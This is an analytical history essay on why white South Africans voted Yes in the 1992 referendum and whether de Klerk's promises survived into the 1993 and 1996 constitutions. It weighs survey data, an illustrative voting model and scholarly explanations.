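Politicians and scholars have offered four reasons for the result: refusing had become too damaging, the collapse of Soviet communism had made the ANC less frightening, voters trusted de Klerk, and many whites had come to think apartheid wrong. All four could have influenced the same voter, but each would have shifted white opinion at a different time, so surveys from the period allow a rough test.

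### What white people expected

Kaufman brought together most of the useful surveys. Some come from a series that Chris de Kock published in 1996, and others from data the Human Sciences Research Council shared with Kaufman.

| Date | Subject of the question to white respondents | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Their future under "a government consisting of whites, coloureds, Indians and Africans" | 47% good, 32% bad |
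| April 1990 | The same | 63% good, 20% bad |
| 1990 | Their future under an "African majority government" | 92% bad |
| 1990 | Their future if the three-chamber system continued | 29% good, 37% bad |
| November 1988 | Negotiations with the ANC | 30% in favour |
| 1990, after de Klerk changed policy | The same | 60% in favour |
| January 1991 | Hope for a peaceful future, compared with a year earlier | 56% had more |
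| February 1992 | The same | 48% had more |

White people clearly distinguished between sharing a government with black people and living under one that black people controlled. The survey question's wording helped them do this, because "a government consisting of" all four groups left open who would lead it. A respondent could picture a cabinet much like the existing one with some black ministers added.

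If 92 percent of voters still thought majority rule would be bad in March 1992, at most eight in every hundred can have voted Yes because they supported it. Yes won 68.7 percent, so at least 60 in every hundred voted Yes despite thinking majority rule would be bad. Opinion may have softened in the two years between the survey and the vote, but the figure had stayed between 86 and 93 percent since 1985. Even if it had dropped to 70 percent, more than half of the Yes voters would still have thought majority rule bad.

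Politicsweb's *White attitudes to black majority rule in South Africa* reports a 1987 survey of 1,012 white people in which 82 percent of Afrikaners and 79 percent of English speakers agreed that white incomes and living standards would suffer under black majority rule. Large majorities of both groups expected their physical safety to be threatened. Only 8 percent of Afrikaners and 15 percent of English speakers thought the language and culture of white society would be protected.

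### How someone who feared majority rule could vote Yes

A simple calculation shows how a voter with these fears could still support the talks. The numbers are invented for illustration, since no survey measured the real values.

Let p be the voter's estimate of the probability that the talks would end in guaranteed power-sharing. The probability that they would end in majority rule is then 1 − p. The voter gives each outcome a value from 0 (a catastrophe) to 100 (ideal): S for power-sharing, M for majority rule and R for refusing to negotiate. The voter says Yes if

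p × S + (1 − p) × M > R

As long as the voter prefers power-sharing to majority rule, this is the same as

p > (R − M) / (S − M)

A Yes vote made sense for a white voter who trusted de Klerk's promise of power-sharing enough. Suppose the voter valued power-sharing at 70, majority rule at 20 and refusing to negotiate at 40. If a Yes would lead to either power-sharing or majority rule, it was the better choice only if the voter thought power-sharing was more than 40 percent likely.

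| Voter's beliefs | p | S | M | R | Value of voting Yes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 70 | 20 | 40 | 50 | Yes |
| Doubts that de Klerk can get power-sharing | 0.3 | 70 | 20 | 40 | 35 | No |
| Thinks refusing would be fairly cheap | 0.6 | 70 | 20 | 55 | 50 | No |
| Doubts de Klerk, but fears majority rule less | 0.3 | 70 | 40 | 40 | 49 | Yes |

The four explanations involve different parts of this sum. Sanctions and unrest lower R. Trust in de Klerk raises p. The end of the Soviet Union could raise M, if it made an ANC government less alarming. Voters who have come to believe that apartheid is wrong value refusal less and both alternatives more.

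Refusing was also a gamble, so R is an average of several possible futures. A voter who thought white rule could last another generation would give R a fairly high value. One who thought a No would only delay majority rule and bring it about on worse terms would value refusal below negotiated majority rule, and so would vote Yes even with no hope of power-sharing.

Voters do not weigh gains and losses as evenly as in the formula. Kaufman draws on experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people take risks more readily to avoid a loss than to make a gain. He argues that the National Party used this tendency by presenting a No as a certain loss. But the Conservatives could use it too, by presenting a Yes as the certain loss of white control and a No as a risk worth taking to prevent it. The tendency does not explain why voters accepted the National Party's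 description over the Conservatives'.

### Refusing had become too costly

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson set out a well-known theory of why rulers share the vote, first in an article, *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), and later in a book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In their account, people without a vote can sometimes threaten a revolt, and the rulers can repress them, give them benefits or give them political power. Offering benefits often fails because everyone knows the rulers can take them back once the danger has passed. Giving people the vote is a more believable promise because it is harder to reverse and gives the new voters a say over future policy. Rulers therefore extend the franchise when smaller concessions no longer work and repression would be worse for them than democracy.

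Much of this fits South Africa. P. W. Botha's three-chamber parliament and township councils were smaller concessions of this kind, but they did not prevent the uprising of 1985 and 1986. By the time he had crushed it, his government had run out of reforms it could make alone. One former cabinet member told Kaufman that ministers still considered the country largely ungovernable.

Most white voters did not expect a revolution to succeed. In January 1990, just before de Klerk legalised the ANC, the South African Institute of International Affairs sent questionnaires to a panel of 2,000 white households, and just over 80 percent replied. Du Pisani (1990) reported in *What Do We Think?* that 40 percent definitely agreed that the police and army could control internal unrest indefinitely, and another 37 percent were inclined to agree.

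Confidence in the security forces rose slightly, from 73 percent in 1988 to 77 percent in 1990, if people who were only inclined to agree are counted in both years. Du Pisani concluded that it had fallen sharply, but he seems to have counted those people only in 1988. The 1988 figures for agreement and disagreement add up to more than 99 percent, so the 73 percent must include them.

The same respondents had much less faith that force would solve the problem. Only 36 percent of Afrikaans speakers and 18 percent of English speakers agreed that the emergency regulations would stop the spread of ANC influence among black people, down from 50 and 31 percent in 1988. White people thought that the state could suppress the ANC but not eliminate it, which meant paying for repression year after year. That belief is enough for Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, in which rulers may give way to a revolt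 they could defeat if defeating it costs too much.

The political scientist Elisabeth Wood explained how such costs turned into political pressure in *Forging Democracy from Below* (2000), which compares South Africa with El Salvador. She argues that years of strikes and protest by poor people lowered the profits the wealthy could expect from the old system. Business owners who had relied on the state to control their workers began to prefer a settlement in which the poor gained political equality and the rich kept their property.

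Kaufman's history of South African business supports her argument. Firms that needed more black workers, and more skilled ones, spent the 1970s pressing the government to relax its controls on black migration. In 1979 they backed legal recognition of black trade unions because they wanted orderly labour relations. By 1985 business leaders were visiting the exiled ANC in Zambia, and a year later a national federation of industrialists called for universal suffrage.

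Business owners had few votes, though they paid for much of the Yes campaign and canvassed their employees. Wood's argument therefore explains the pressure on de Klerk better than it explains the 1.9 million votes. Many white voters also had different interests from the industrialists, who could move their money abroad if an ANC government taxed it heavily. A farmer could not move a farm, and a clerk in a government office depended on the state continuing to favour white applicants. Acemoglu and Robinson similarly argue that landowners have more to fear from democracy than owners of capital. The regional results are consistent with this, since No did best in the farming country of the northern Transvaal and worst in Cape Town and Durban. But the rural north was also more Afrikaans and more conservative, and the results cannot separate these influences.

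Timing is a greater problem for this explanation. Foreign banks stopped renewing loans in 1985, and the uprising was at its worst in 1985 and 1986. Yet in November 1988, after three years of this pressure, only 30 percent of white people supported talks with the ANC. The pressure may have prepared them to change their minds, but something else must have happened between 1988 and 1990 to make them do it.

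The costs also did not persuade white people that their critics were right. The institute's 1992 survey, again called *What do we Think?*, found that white people "reluctantly accepted negotiations" and were hostile to the countries that applied sanctions. People might be expected to respond to pressure this way, and the findings are hard to reconcile with a general change of heart.

### Soviet communism had collapsed

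Former National Party leaders told Kaufman that the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe was essential to their decision to negotiate, because the ANC no longer looked like part of a Soviet plan. De Klerk, whom Kaufman interviewed in 2010, also said the public followed him partly because the communist threat had declined. The Berlin Wall opened during the period in which white support for talks doubled, which fits this explanation.

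White voters seem to have been slower than their leaders to drop the idea of a communist threat. Du Pisani's respondents received their questionnaires about ten weeks after the Berlin Wall opened, and only 26 percent agreed that the government exaggerated the threat, up slightly from 21 percent in 1988. Among Afrikaans speakers the figure was 15 percent, compared with 41 percent of English speakers. The question is an imperfect measure of fear, since someone could think that the government had described the threat accurately and that it was now passing.

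Fear of the neighbouring countries was declining more clearly. White support for army attacks on guerrilla bases across the border fell from 82 percent in 1986 to 63 percent in 1988 and 54 percent in January 1990. The share of white people who saw Zimbabwe's government as a threat to South Africa fell from 74 to 57 percent between 1988 and 1990. The biggest drop in support for cross-border attacks came before 1989, so the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe cannot have caused it.

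The figures on majority rule fit this explanation even less well. If the end of Soviet power had made an ANC government seem tolerable, fewer people should have expected black majority rule to be bad. But 92 percent expected it to be bad in 1990, near the top of the range since 1985. The fears in the 1987 survey were about crime, income and language, and the fall of the Berlin Wall did little to ease them.

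White people also felt less safe as the Cold War ended. The share who feared for their own or their family's safety rose from 24 percent in 1986 to 49 percent in April 1990. The share who said they personally felt unsafe rose from 9 percent in September 1987 to 29 percent in March 1990 and 39 percent in September 1991. According to Kaufman's theory, people who sense physical danger turn towards hard-line leaders, so these fears should have helped the Conservatives, and may well have done so in the by-elections.

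The Soviet collapse probably influenced voters mainly through their leaders. It helped persuade de Klerk to open talks, and most white people then accepted the change. It may also have made voters think a good deal was more likely. Sussman writes that the National Party (NP) expected to push a weakened ANC into terms that favoured the NP. A voter who shared this expectation could fear the ANC and still expect de Klerk to get a good deal from it.

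### Voters trusted de Klerk

The best evidence for the leader's influence is how quickly white opinion changed when he changed his position. When the government opposed talks with the ANC, 30 percent of white people supported them. Less than two years later, the government favoured talks and 60 percent of white people supported them. The 1988 edition of *What do we Think?* had reported that white opinion was hardening, so there was little sign that it would change this much.

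From October 1987 to April 1990, between 70 and 73 percent of white people told pollsters that they supported the "government's reform policy". In 1987 that policy meant a state of emergency and a parliament without black members, and in April 1990 it meant negotiating with Nelson Mandela. Many respondents must have been supporting whatever the government was doing. One of de Klerk's ministers told Kaufman that voters follow their leaders "blindly". A reformist member of parliament recalled that his constituents had sworn at his ideas in the 1980s and then told him, "clearly you believe it, so we trust you".

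De Klerk's conservative record reassured nervous NP supporters once he turned to reform, an advantage that a liberal would have lacked. "I had the credentials," he told Kaufman. He had spent the 1980s as a leader of the party's conservatives, and Fanie Cloete, a former government constitutional planner, told Sussman that de Klerk had set back serious reform by at least three or four years by opposing any sharing of power with black people.

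In Kaufman's table, 68.9 percent of white respondents in July 1992 thought de Klerk was sincere about wanting a non-racial democracy. Later in the paper, he says "nearly 69%" trusted de Klerk but dates the figure to September 1991. The July date is more likely to be right because it appears with the question's wording and the corresponding figures for Mandela. The paper has at least one other dating error. It quotes the ballot question as dating the reforms from 2 January 1990, but *The 1992 Referendum in South Africa* confirms that the question said 2 February.

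If the survey took place in July 1992, four months after the vote, the figure is poor evidence that trust in de Klerk led people to vote Yes. Some may have said they trusted him because they had already voted for his policy.

Kaufman's analysis avoids this problem because it uses a survey from September 1991, six months before the referendum. Interviewers asked white people how far they agreed that "The current policies of President de Klerk will bring lasting peace to South Africa". Kaufman then used a regression to estimate how well each of several other survey answers predicted this one, holding the rest constant. Four answers best predicted faith in de Klerk's policies.

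| Subject of the answer | Strength of the link |
|---|---|
| Whether de Klerk was sincere about ending racial discrimination | 0.26 |
| Whether schools should be open to all who qualify | 0.24 |
| Whether the respondent's life would be better or worse in the new South Africa | 0.20 |
| How safe the respondent felt | 0.18 |

These strengths are standardised coefficients, which make answers on different scales comparable. A figure of 0.26 means that, among people who gave the same other three answers, those who scored one standard deviation higher on believing de Klerk sincere scored, on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on expecting his policies to bring peace. The people with the most faith in his policies were those who trusted him, accepted integrated schools, felt safe and expected to live well.

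Together, the four answers account for about 36 percent of the variance in how much faith respondents had. That is fairly high for a survey of individual opinions, but it leaves almost two-thirds unexplained.

Kaufman presents the result as an analysis of white support for negotiations, but the statement he used does not mention negotiations or voting. A liberal could have doubted that peace was coming and still voted Yes, and a Conservative could have voted No because he expected the talks to bring peace through surrender. Belief in de Klerk's sincerity and belief in his policies are so similar that they may partly be the same attitude measured twice, which would inflate the link between them. Kaufman considers feelings about de Klerk more important than views on schools, but 0.26 and 0.24 are too close to support that ranking.

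He also analysed a survey from the eve of the referendum, which asked about an interim government that would include "the total population", a question closer to the subject of the talks. Fear, racial prejudice and optimism about the economy again predicted people's answers, as did approval of restrictions on freedom. The survey did not ask about de Klerk, so it cannot confirm that trust in him mattered.

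White voters' trust in de Klerk also had limits. About a third voted No, and those in Potchefstroom had rejected his candidate four weeks before the referendum. P. W. Botha's call for a No vote seems to have changed few minds, although he had led the same party until 1989. White voters followed de Klerk partly because he promised what they wanted, a continued share of power in government. Trust explains why they believed him, but they might not have followed him without that promise.

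### Many whites had come to think apartheid wrong

White institutions that had once defended apartheid turned against it during the 1980s. In 1982 the World Alliance of Reformed Churches suspended the Dutch Reformed Church, to which most Afrikaners belonged, for supporting apartheid. The church opened its membership to all races in 1986 and condemned apartheid as a sin in 1989. Academics at Stellenbosch, the university that educated much of the Afrikaner elite, issued a statement against apartheid in 1987. De Klerk later wrote that working with Coloured and Indian members of the three-chamber parliament had moderated his own views on race.

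Afrikaner opposition to racially mixed schools also fell, from 86 percent in 1988 to 53 percent in July 1992. Even if the two surveys differed in method, a fall of 33 points is too large to dismiss.

How much white opinion on race appears to have changed depends on the survey question. In 1991 two-thirds of white people agreed at least partly that race should play no role in the provision of education. In July 1992, 42 percent favoured integrated schools and 42 percent opposed them. In the same survey 74 percent opposed mixed marriages, while 47 percent opposed integrated suburbs and 37 percent supported them. If the survey reflected the electorate, at least two in five white voters must have voted Yes to the talks while objecting to marriage between races. These views are compatible, since someone can think it wrong to deny people the vote because of their race and still not want them in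 the family.

The belief that apartheid was unjust is also difficult to distinguish from the belief that it had failed. The poet N. P. van Wyk Louw had made the moral case to Afrikaners decades earlier, writing that he "would rather go down than survive in injustice". The argument that spread through the Afrikaner establishment in the 1980s was more practical, and people could accept it without thinking that black people had a right to govern. In 1986 the Broederbond, a secret society that had long shaped NP policy, circulated a document that described excluding black people from the highest level of government as a threat to white survival. Piet Cillié, a newspaper editor who had been one of apartheid's fiercest defenders, wrote in the same decade that Afrikaners had clung too long to "the dream of a homelands policy".

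The Yes campaign appealed to conscience as well as to self-interest. In one newspaper advertisement, the NP imagined future generations saying of white South Africans, "They voted for evil when they could have voted for good." It also warned that "the world is going to judge us", appealing to the fear of disgrace as much as to a sense of justice.

A change in moral opinion cannot explain most of the Yes vote. Nearly everyone who looked forward to a shared government dreaded a black majority one, and voters who believed in equal citizenship would have had less reason to insist on power-sharing. But moral doubts did make a No harder to defend, because the Conservatives were asking people to suffer isolation and unrest for a system that their own church now called sinful.

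### Did the campaign win the vote?

Kaufman gives two explanations for the Yes vote. In his summary, he lists the NP's "clever framing" of the choice among the main reasons for white support. But when he discusses the result, he reports that the government's private polls had shown steady two-thirds support for reform, and concludes that the Yes campaign "simply stabilized existing public opinion".

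The private polls are weaker evidence than they seem. Kaufman learned of them from one anonymous interview about eighteen years after the vote, and he does not say when the government commissioned them or what questions were used. Unless the government broke its own ban on polling during the campaign, the polls measured support for reform before the campaign was fully under way, so they cannot show how the campaign affected that support.

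Other evidence nonetheless supports the two-thirds figure. In February 1992, 67 percent of white people said they felt close to the National Party, although some of them also felt close to the Conservatives, since the two parties' figures add up to more than 100 percent. Public polls that put support for reform or talks at 58 to 60 percent are consistent with the two-thirds figure. If 58 percent of all respondents were in favour and about 16 percent had no opinion, 69 percent of those with an opinion were in favour. The NP and DP together had also won about the same share of the vote in 1989 as Yes won in 1992.

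The Yes campaign probably did not persuade many opponents of reform, but it may have won back supporters who had been wavering since the by-elections. Saatchi & Saatchi, the agency that ran the government's advertising for the 1983 referendum, also ran this campaign. Its focus on de Klerk reminded people who already trusted him what would happen if he resigned. Nobody can say how many of them would have stayed at home or voted No if they had heard only the Conservatives.

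### Which reasons counted most

For No to win, a little more than a quarter of Yes voters would have had to vote No instead. A reason could therefore have decided the result only if at least that many people voted Yes because of it.

The 30 percent who already supported talks with the ANC in November 1988 did not need de Klerk to persuade them to vote Yes, but they were too few to win. Many were probably supporters of the DP, which won 20 percent of the vote the following year, and moral objections to apartheid were probably most common in this group.

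Roughly another 30 percent of white adults came to support talks with the ANC between 1988 and 1990, and they decided the result. The consequences of refusing to negotiate and the doubts about apartheid already existed in 1988 but had not yet persuaded them. They changed their minds after changes in the international situation helped to change government policy. De Klerk told them that talks would lead to a shared government, and most of them believed him. By 1992 they could also see much more clearly what they would lose by refusing, because foreign trade and international sport had begun to return and a No vote threatened both.

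These voters needed both trust in de Klerk and fear of the alternative to vote Yes. In the illustration, a voter who values power-sharing at 70 and majority rule at 20 says Yes only if p is fairly high and R is fairly low. De Klerk therefore had reason to talk about power-sharing in every speech while his advertisements dwelt on unemployment and isolation.

It also leaves open what would have happened if he had asked white voters to accept majority rule. Nearly all of them thought it would be bad, but the surveys had them judge each possible future separately. Kaufman reports no question about whether majority rule would be worse than going back to sanctions and a state of emergency.

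## What did the mandate change, and were the promises kept?

The Yes vote ended the Conservative Party's claim to speak for white South Africans and any real prospect of another white election. It helped de Klerk much less in his bargaining with the ANC. The constitutions of 1993 and 1996 contained most of the rights and safeguards he had listed for voters, but the guarantee of power-sharing was temporary, and he never held a second referendum.

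### The Conservatives divide

The Conservatives had taken up de Klerk's challenge to win the referendum before demanding an election, so they could not easily dismiss the result. On 19 March The Christian Science Monitor reported that the party was divided between members who wanted to negotiate and those who wanted a nationwide resistance campaign to force a white general election. Wim Booyse, the Pretoria analyst, said the right now had to choose "between partition and participation".

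No such campaign succeeded, and white voters never elected another House of Assembly. The CP could not have forced an early election while the NP held its majority, but the referendum made it much less likely that frightened NP members would defect to the CP and end that majority. Sussman credits the referendum with strengthening the NP's unity, and Leon Wessels, one of de Klerk's ministers, called it a "knockout blow".

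Later in 1992, Andries Beyers, who had won Potchefstroom for the CP that February, left with some of its moderates to form the Afrikaner Volksunie ("Afrikaner People's Union"). The new party wanted a smaller Afrikaner territory and was willing to negotiate for it. Beyers later said he had founded it because the right had to adapt after the referendum, which is better evidence of the vote's influence than the timing alone.

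The CP was already divided over negotiations before the referendum forced it to take a position. Its moderates had wanted to join CODESA, and the ANC had been trying to influence the right through secret contacts. Sussman cites press reports from 1991 that ANC representatives had met leaders of right-wing groups outside parliament at least three times. Beyers returned to the NP in November 1993, having decided that multiracial democracy was inevitable.

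The rest of the CP also changed course. In October 1992 it allied with Buthelezi's Inkatha and the rulers of two homelands, Bophuthatswana and Ciskei, to demand strong self-governing regions. Having campaigned to restore apartheid, it now depended on black allies. It joined the talks when they resumed in 1993, then walked out and boycotted the 1994 election.

Constand Viljoen, a retired head of the Defence Force, broke with the boycott and led a new party, the Freedom Front, into that election. It won 424,555 votes in the national ballot, less than half the 1992 No vote, and about 640,000 in the provincial ballot held at the same time. Giliomee (1997), in *Surrender without Defeat*, writes that Afrikaners split almost equally between the NP and the right-wing parties. That is hard to reconcile with these totals unless he also counted people who stayed at home.

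The referendum did not end armed resistance from the far right. In June 1993 AWB supporters drove an armoured car through the glass front of the building near Johannesburg where the parties were negotiating, and briefly occupied the chamber. Sussman argues that the referendum had left the right only two options, joining the talks or rebelling. Some on the far right chose rebellion, but they could no longer claim that most whites supported them.

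### Overconfidence and the deadlock of May 1992

Observers expected the vote to speed up the talks. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Yes' to South Africa's Future*, an editorial published two days after the poll, said the negotiations were nearing completion. Political scientists predicted an interim government within four months and an elected assembly by early 1993. Instead, CODESA's second full session opened on 15 May 1992 and broke up the next day without agreement. South Africans did not elect an assembly until April 1994.

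Sussman holds the referendum partly responsible because it made the government overconfident. De Klerk's speech to parliament that April supports this view. He called the process "irreversible", predicted that the NP would keep growing, and invited others to join it because "one does not liquidate a winner". He also told the ANC to rid itself of communism and stop riding "the hobby horse of Apartheid".

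Kobie Coetsee, the justice minister, remarked in a CODESA working group that nobody had expected him to deliver a Yes vote in the Orange Free State. According to the political analyst Steven Friedman, whom Sussman quotes, others took this as a sign that Coetsee felt entitled to set the tone. They did so "in hindsight", after the talks had failed, so the remark is weaker evidence than de Klerk's speech. The ANC may have misjudged the result too, since some of its allies thought whites had endorsed a settlement on any terms.

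The negotiators deadlocked over the majority that an elected assembly would need to adopt the final constitution. The NP wanted three-quarters and the ANC two-thirds. The ANC then offered 70 percent, with 75 percent for the bill of rights, on condition that a referendum of all voters would decide by simple majority if the assembly remained deadlocked for more than six months.

The table shows how many seats a minority would have needed to block a constitution in an assembly of 400.

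| Majority required | Seats needed to adopt | Seats needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 267 | 134 |
| 70 percent | 280 | 121 |
| 75 percent | 300 | 101 |

Giliomee writes that de Klerk expected the NP to win 30 to 35 percent of the vote, which would have given it 120 to 140 seats. The party could comfortably have blocked a constitution alone under a 75 percent rule, but under a two-thirds rule only near the top of that range. In 1994 it won 82 seats, too few to block a constitution alone under a 75 percent, 70 percent or two-thirds rule. With Inkatha's 43 seats it would have had 125, enough under the 70 and 75 percent rules but not under two-thirds.

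The ANC's condition mattered more than the percentages, because it would eventually have let a simple majority in a referendum override any minority in the assembly. De Klerk later accepted the ANC's figures but not the condition. In a memorandum that the Mail & Guardian examined, evidently his reply to Mandela of 2 July, he proposed majorities of 70 percent for the constitution and 75 percent for the bill of rights. If the assembly had not agreed on a text within three years, voters would elect a new assembly and the transitional constitution would stay in force. The newspaper objected that the ANC and its allies would need more than 70 percent of the vote to get a final constitution.

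The NP held these aims before the March referendum. Its plan of September 1991 already included special majorities, and the ANC had proposed its two-thirds rule three weeks before white South Africans voted. The referendum may have made the government slower to settle in April and May, but the two parties would have disagreed about this without it. It is unclear whether an NP still losing by-elections to the Conservatives would have been more willing to compromise, since every concession would have lost it more white votes.

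### From Boipatong to the Record of Understanding

After CODESA broke down, the ANC returned to strikes and demonstrations, beginning with a nationwide stay-away from work on 16 June. The Boipatong killings began the following night. Most of the attackers were Zulu men from a workers' hostel. The ANC accused the government of complicity and, on 24 June, withdrew from negotiations. By Mandela's account, the two sides agreed on almost nothing about how to end the crisis. In a July letter reproduced by South African History Online, he accused de Klerk of treating peripheral issues as fundamental.

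None of this is clearly connected to the referendum. Sussman cites a report that political violence doubled after de Klerk announced the vote, but the ANC and Inkatha had been fighting for years, and killings often rose when the talks reached an important stage. The Yes vote could not stop a war between two organisations whose supporters were not allowed to vote.

In August Roelf Meyer, the government's chief negotiator, and Cyril Ramaphosa, the ANC's secretary general, began meeting to restart the talks. An agreement became more urgent on 7 September, when soldiers of the Ciskei homeland killed 28 ANC supporters marching on its capital, Bisho. On 26 September the government and the ANC signed the Record of Understanding. The government, which had wanted the negotiating parties to write the constitution, agreed that an elected body would write it, subject to principles the parties would settle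 beforehand. The ANC accepted in outline that a government of national unity would hold office during the transition.

Some of de Klerk's white critics argued that the referendum had backfired on him, because he could no longer warn the ANC of a Conservative takeover or a white veto. The timing fits their argument, since de Klerk made a large concession six months after the vote.

Giliomee explains the concession without reference to the referendum. He thinks de Klerk was not tough enough to sit out the ANC's campaign of strikes in July and August, because he feared that a security crackdown would delay the lifting of the remaining sanctions and that the economy might collapse. The NP's arguments were also weak. Whites were not a majority in any region, so the party could not claim territory. It also could not demand a veto as a white party while insisting that it had broken with apartheid.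 After the ANC retreated from nationalisation, the NP could no longer claim that it alone could protect private property.

Foreign support for a white veto had gone too. At what Giliomee calls a critical point in the talks, the senior US official for Africa said that minorities were entitled to safeguards but "cannot expect a veto". The ANC had rejected a white veto long before the referendum, and it could wait longer than a government facing strikes and recession. De Klerk would probably have had to concede an elected assembly anyway, but the Yes vote made it safer for him to do so because the Conservatives could not use the concession to win another by-election, as they had at Potchefstroom.

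### Five years of shared government

The ANC made the next concession. In late 1992 Joe Slovo, a leader of the Communist Party and one of the ANC's main negotiators, proposed a "sunset clause" under which the ANC would share power for a limited period. He reasoned that the movement had not won a war, and that white officials and soldiers could still wreck a new government. "The enemy is not defeated," he wrote that November in the ANC's journal. The ANC's executive endorsed a five-year coalition in February 1993.

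Slovo was worried about white people's power within the state, which the referendum had not reduced. But the vote may have mattered by showing the ANC that de Klerk could bring his voters with him. Sussman interviewed the ANC negotiator Valli Moosa and concludes that the movement saw an advantage in dealing with a strong partner. An agreement to share power with a party that was about to lose its supporters would have been worth little. It is therefore plausible that the referendum helped, though no record shows an ANC leader citing it when the executive made its decision.

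Full talks resumed in April 1993 with 26 parties, now including the CP. The parties formally decided by consensus, but in practice agreement between the ANC and the NP was usually "sufficient". After the murder of Chris Hani that month, Mandela appealed for calm on national television. The negotiators were anxious to show black South Africans some progress, and in June they announced an election for April 1994. By then events had made the referendum largely irrelevant.

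Under the interim constitution, any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim cabinet posts in proportion to its size, and any party with at least 80 could appoint a deputy president. De Klerk had wanted the cabinet to share decisions formally, but Mandela insisted that the president must have the last word. Giliomee writes that when the white cabinet met to approve the deal, one minister shouted at de Klerk that he had "given South Africa away". The three-chamber parliament enacted the constitution that December.

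The NP won 20.4 percent of the vote in April 1994 and the ANC won 62.6 percent. About half of the NP's votes came from people who were not white. De Klerk became one of Mandela's two deputy presidents, and his party received six cabinet posts. But the NP had no veto in cabinet, and the ANC could pass ordinary laws alone.

On 9 May 1996, the day after the elected assembly adopted a final constitution with NP votes, the NP announced that it was leaving the government. According to the World Bank, the party had felt for some time that its influence was declining. The new constitution did not provide for joint decision-making, which strengthened members who wanted to go into opposition. The power-sharing government was meant to run until 1999. Inkatha stayed, and the ANC then held 24 of the 27 cabinet posts.

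### The promises beside the two constitutions

The table compares what de Klerk and the NP offered before the referendum with what the two constitutions provided.

| Promise before the vote | Interim constitution, 1993 | Final constitution, 1996 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill of rights | Yes, enforceable by courts | Yes, and broader | Yes |
| Independent courts | Yes, with a new Constitutional Court | Yes | Yes |
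| Two chambers, both able to stop laws | Senate with ten members from each province; a joint sitting could overrule it on most bills | Council of provinces; the National Assembly could overrule it on ordinary bills | The second chamber, but not most of its power |
| Collective executive of party leaders, deciding by consensus | One president with the final say; larger parties had a right to cabinet posts | President chooses the cabinet; shared cabinet expires in 1999 | Only in part, and temporarily |
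| Power for minority parties to block certain laws | No veto over ordinary laws; two-thirds needed for a final constitution | No veto over ordinary laws; two-thirds needed for most amendments | No, except over constitutional change |
| Strong regions | Nine provinces with their own legislatures | The same provinces with somewhat weaker powers | In part |
| Language rights and community-based schools | Eleven official languages; schooling in a chosen language where practicable | Similar, with a right to found private schools | In part |
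| Second referendum if the settlement differed "substantially" | None | None | Depends on that word |

In a 2012 article for the Mail & Guardian, de Klerk wrote that the mandate had enabled him "to nail down virtually all the goals" from his speeches before the vote. Giliomee came close to the opposite conclusion in 1997, when he wrote that the NP had failed to achieve any of its major political and cultural objectives.

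De Klerk and Giliomee were judging different lists of promises. De Klerk was thinking of the long list he gave campaign audiences, most of which the ANC had already accepted. The parties also settled some of the points he had described as open, including property rights, a market economy and the protection of civil servants' jobs, on terms white voters could accept. Giliomee was thinking of the NP's 1991 plan, with its rotating presidency, and of Afrikaans schools, which had to make room for teaching in English. De Klerk's claim is fair for his list as a whole but wrong about power-sharing, the only item that would have guaranteed his voters a place in government.

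In 1994 the ANC was 15 seats short of two-thirds in the Assembly, so it needed other parties to pass the final constitution. Their power to block it was limited, however, because the interim constitution allowed a national referendum to approve a text with 60 percent if the assembly could not reach two-thirds, and the ANC had just won 62.6 percent of the vote. The ANC had therefore obtained a version of the condition the NP refused at CODESA, with a higher threshold.

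The ANC won 279 seats in 2004, enough to pass most constitutional amendments in the Assembly without other parties' votes. Under de Klerk's 70 percent rule it would have been one seat short. The ANC did not use that majority to change the Bill of Rights. But in 2012 ANC discussion papers proposed altering the provincial system and reviewing property rights, and de Klerk complained in an article that basic provisions of the settlement were under threat.

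### "Surrender"

On 21 January 1997, two weeks before the final constitution took effect, de Klerk said the decision "to surrender the right to national sovereignty" was one of the most painful any leader could face. He said that most nations would risk total war before giving up that right, and that his people had given up a dream that generations of their ancestors had struggled for.

De Klerk meant this as a description of sacrifice, but many Afrikaners took it as a confession. Braid (1997) reported in *De Klerk denies Afrikaner sell-out jibes* that *Die Burger* and *Rapport*, newspapers that had long supported the NP, accused him of selling out the Afrikaners' right to self-determination. They also seized on claims in a new book that the ANC had been surprised at how easily the NP gave in. *Rapport*'s editor, Izak de Villiers, called on the Afrikaans community to mount a "recovery action".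 Braid thought this was possibly the most vicious campaign against an NP leader in more than forty years.

The press attacks that Braid described were about what de Klerk had conceded. Critics also charged that he had never let white voters judge those concessions. Sussman notes that critics later faulted him for not keeping his pledge of a referendum on an agreed draft. The suspicion that he had called an early vote to avoid a later one dated from February 1992, and Green Left repeated it from the left after the vote. Giliomee adds that de Klerk had asked white voters only to endorse negotiations, well before the serious bargaining started, and had then delivered the majority rule he had promised to prevent.

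De Klerk rejected the accusation of a sell-out. "It wasn't a defeat," he said in February 1997. He called the settlement a historic accord that had saved the country from civil war, and said he had nothing to apologise for. But he admitted that the anger had grass-roots support in a community that felt "hounded". He continued to present the constitution as what his voters had chosen. In *Defending the constitution and looking to the future*, de Klerk (2019) said he had set up a foundation to protect it out of a "residual duty" to everyone who had voted Yes. On the constitution's thirtieth anniversary, the FW de Klerk Foundation (2026) was still defending it.

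### Did he owe white voters a second vote?

De Klerk had promised another referendum only if the settlement differed "substantially" from the one he had described. The best argument that it did not is that the interim constitution guaranteed minority parties seats in the cabinet and contained nearly everything on his list. He had never said during the campaign how long power-sharing would last. An elected assembly wrote the final constitution, which dropped power-sharing, and the NP voted for that constitution.

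This argument fails because de Klerk already knew the terms of the interim constitution in December 1993. It gave the president the final decision, gave minority parties no veto over ordinary laws, and limited the shared cabinet to five years. None of the principles binding the elected assembly required it to renew that arrangement. Before the vote, de Klerk had said that any binding agreement would rest on power-sharing, and his party's plan had set no expiry date for it. Someone who voted Yes to get a permanent share of power received a temporary one without a veto. That difference is substantial in the ordinary sense of the word, so under the terms of his promise he should have held a second referendum.

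De Klerk had the legal power to call another referendum, and he considered it. The Independent's *De Klerk threatens to call poll to foil the right* reported that in 1993 he told an NP congress that a referendum on the country's commitment to a democratic constitution might be the only way to ensure a peaceful election. But he wanted this vote to defeat the black and white parties boycotting the talks. According to Green Left's *ANC rejects referendum move*, the ANC replied that he could not decide this alone and asked how a vote could be fair in homelands without free political activity. The ANC's objection implies that the referendum would have been open to all races, so it would not have given white voters the separate judgement they had been promised.

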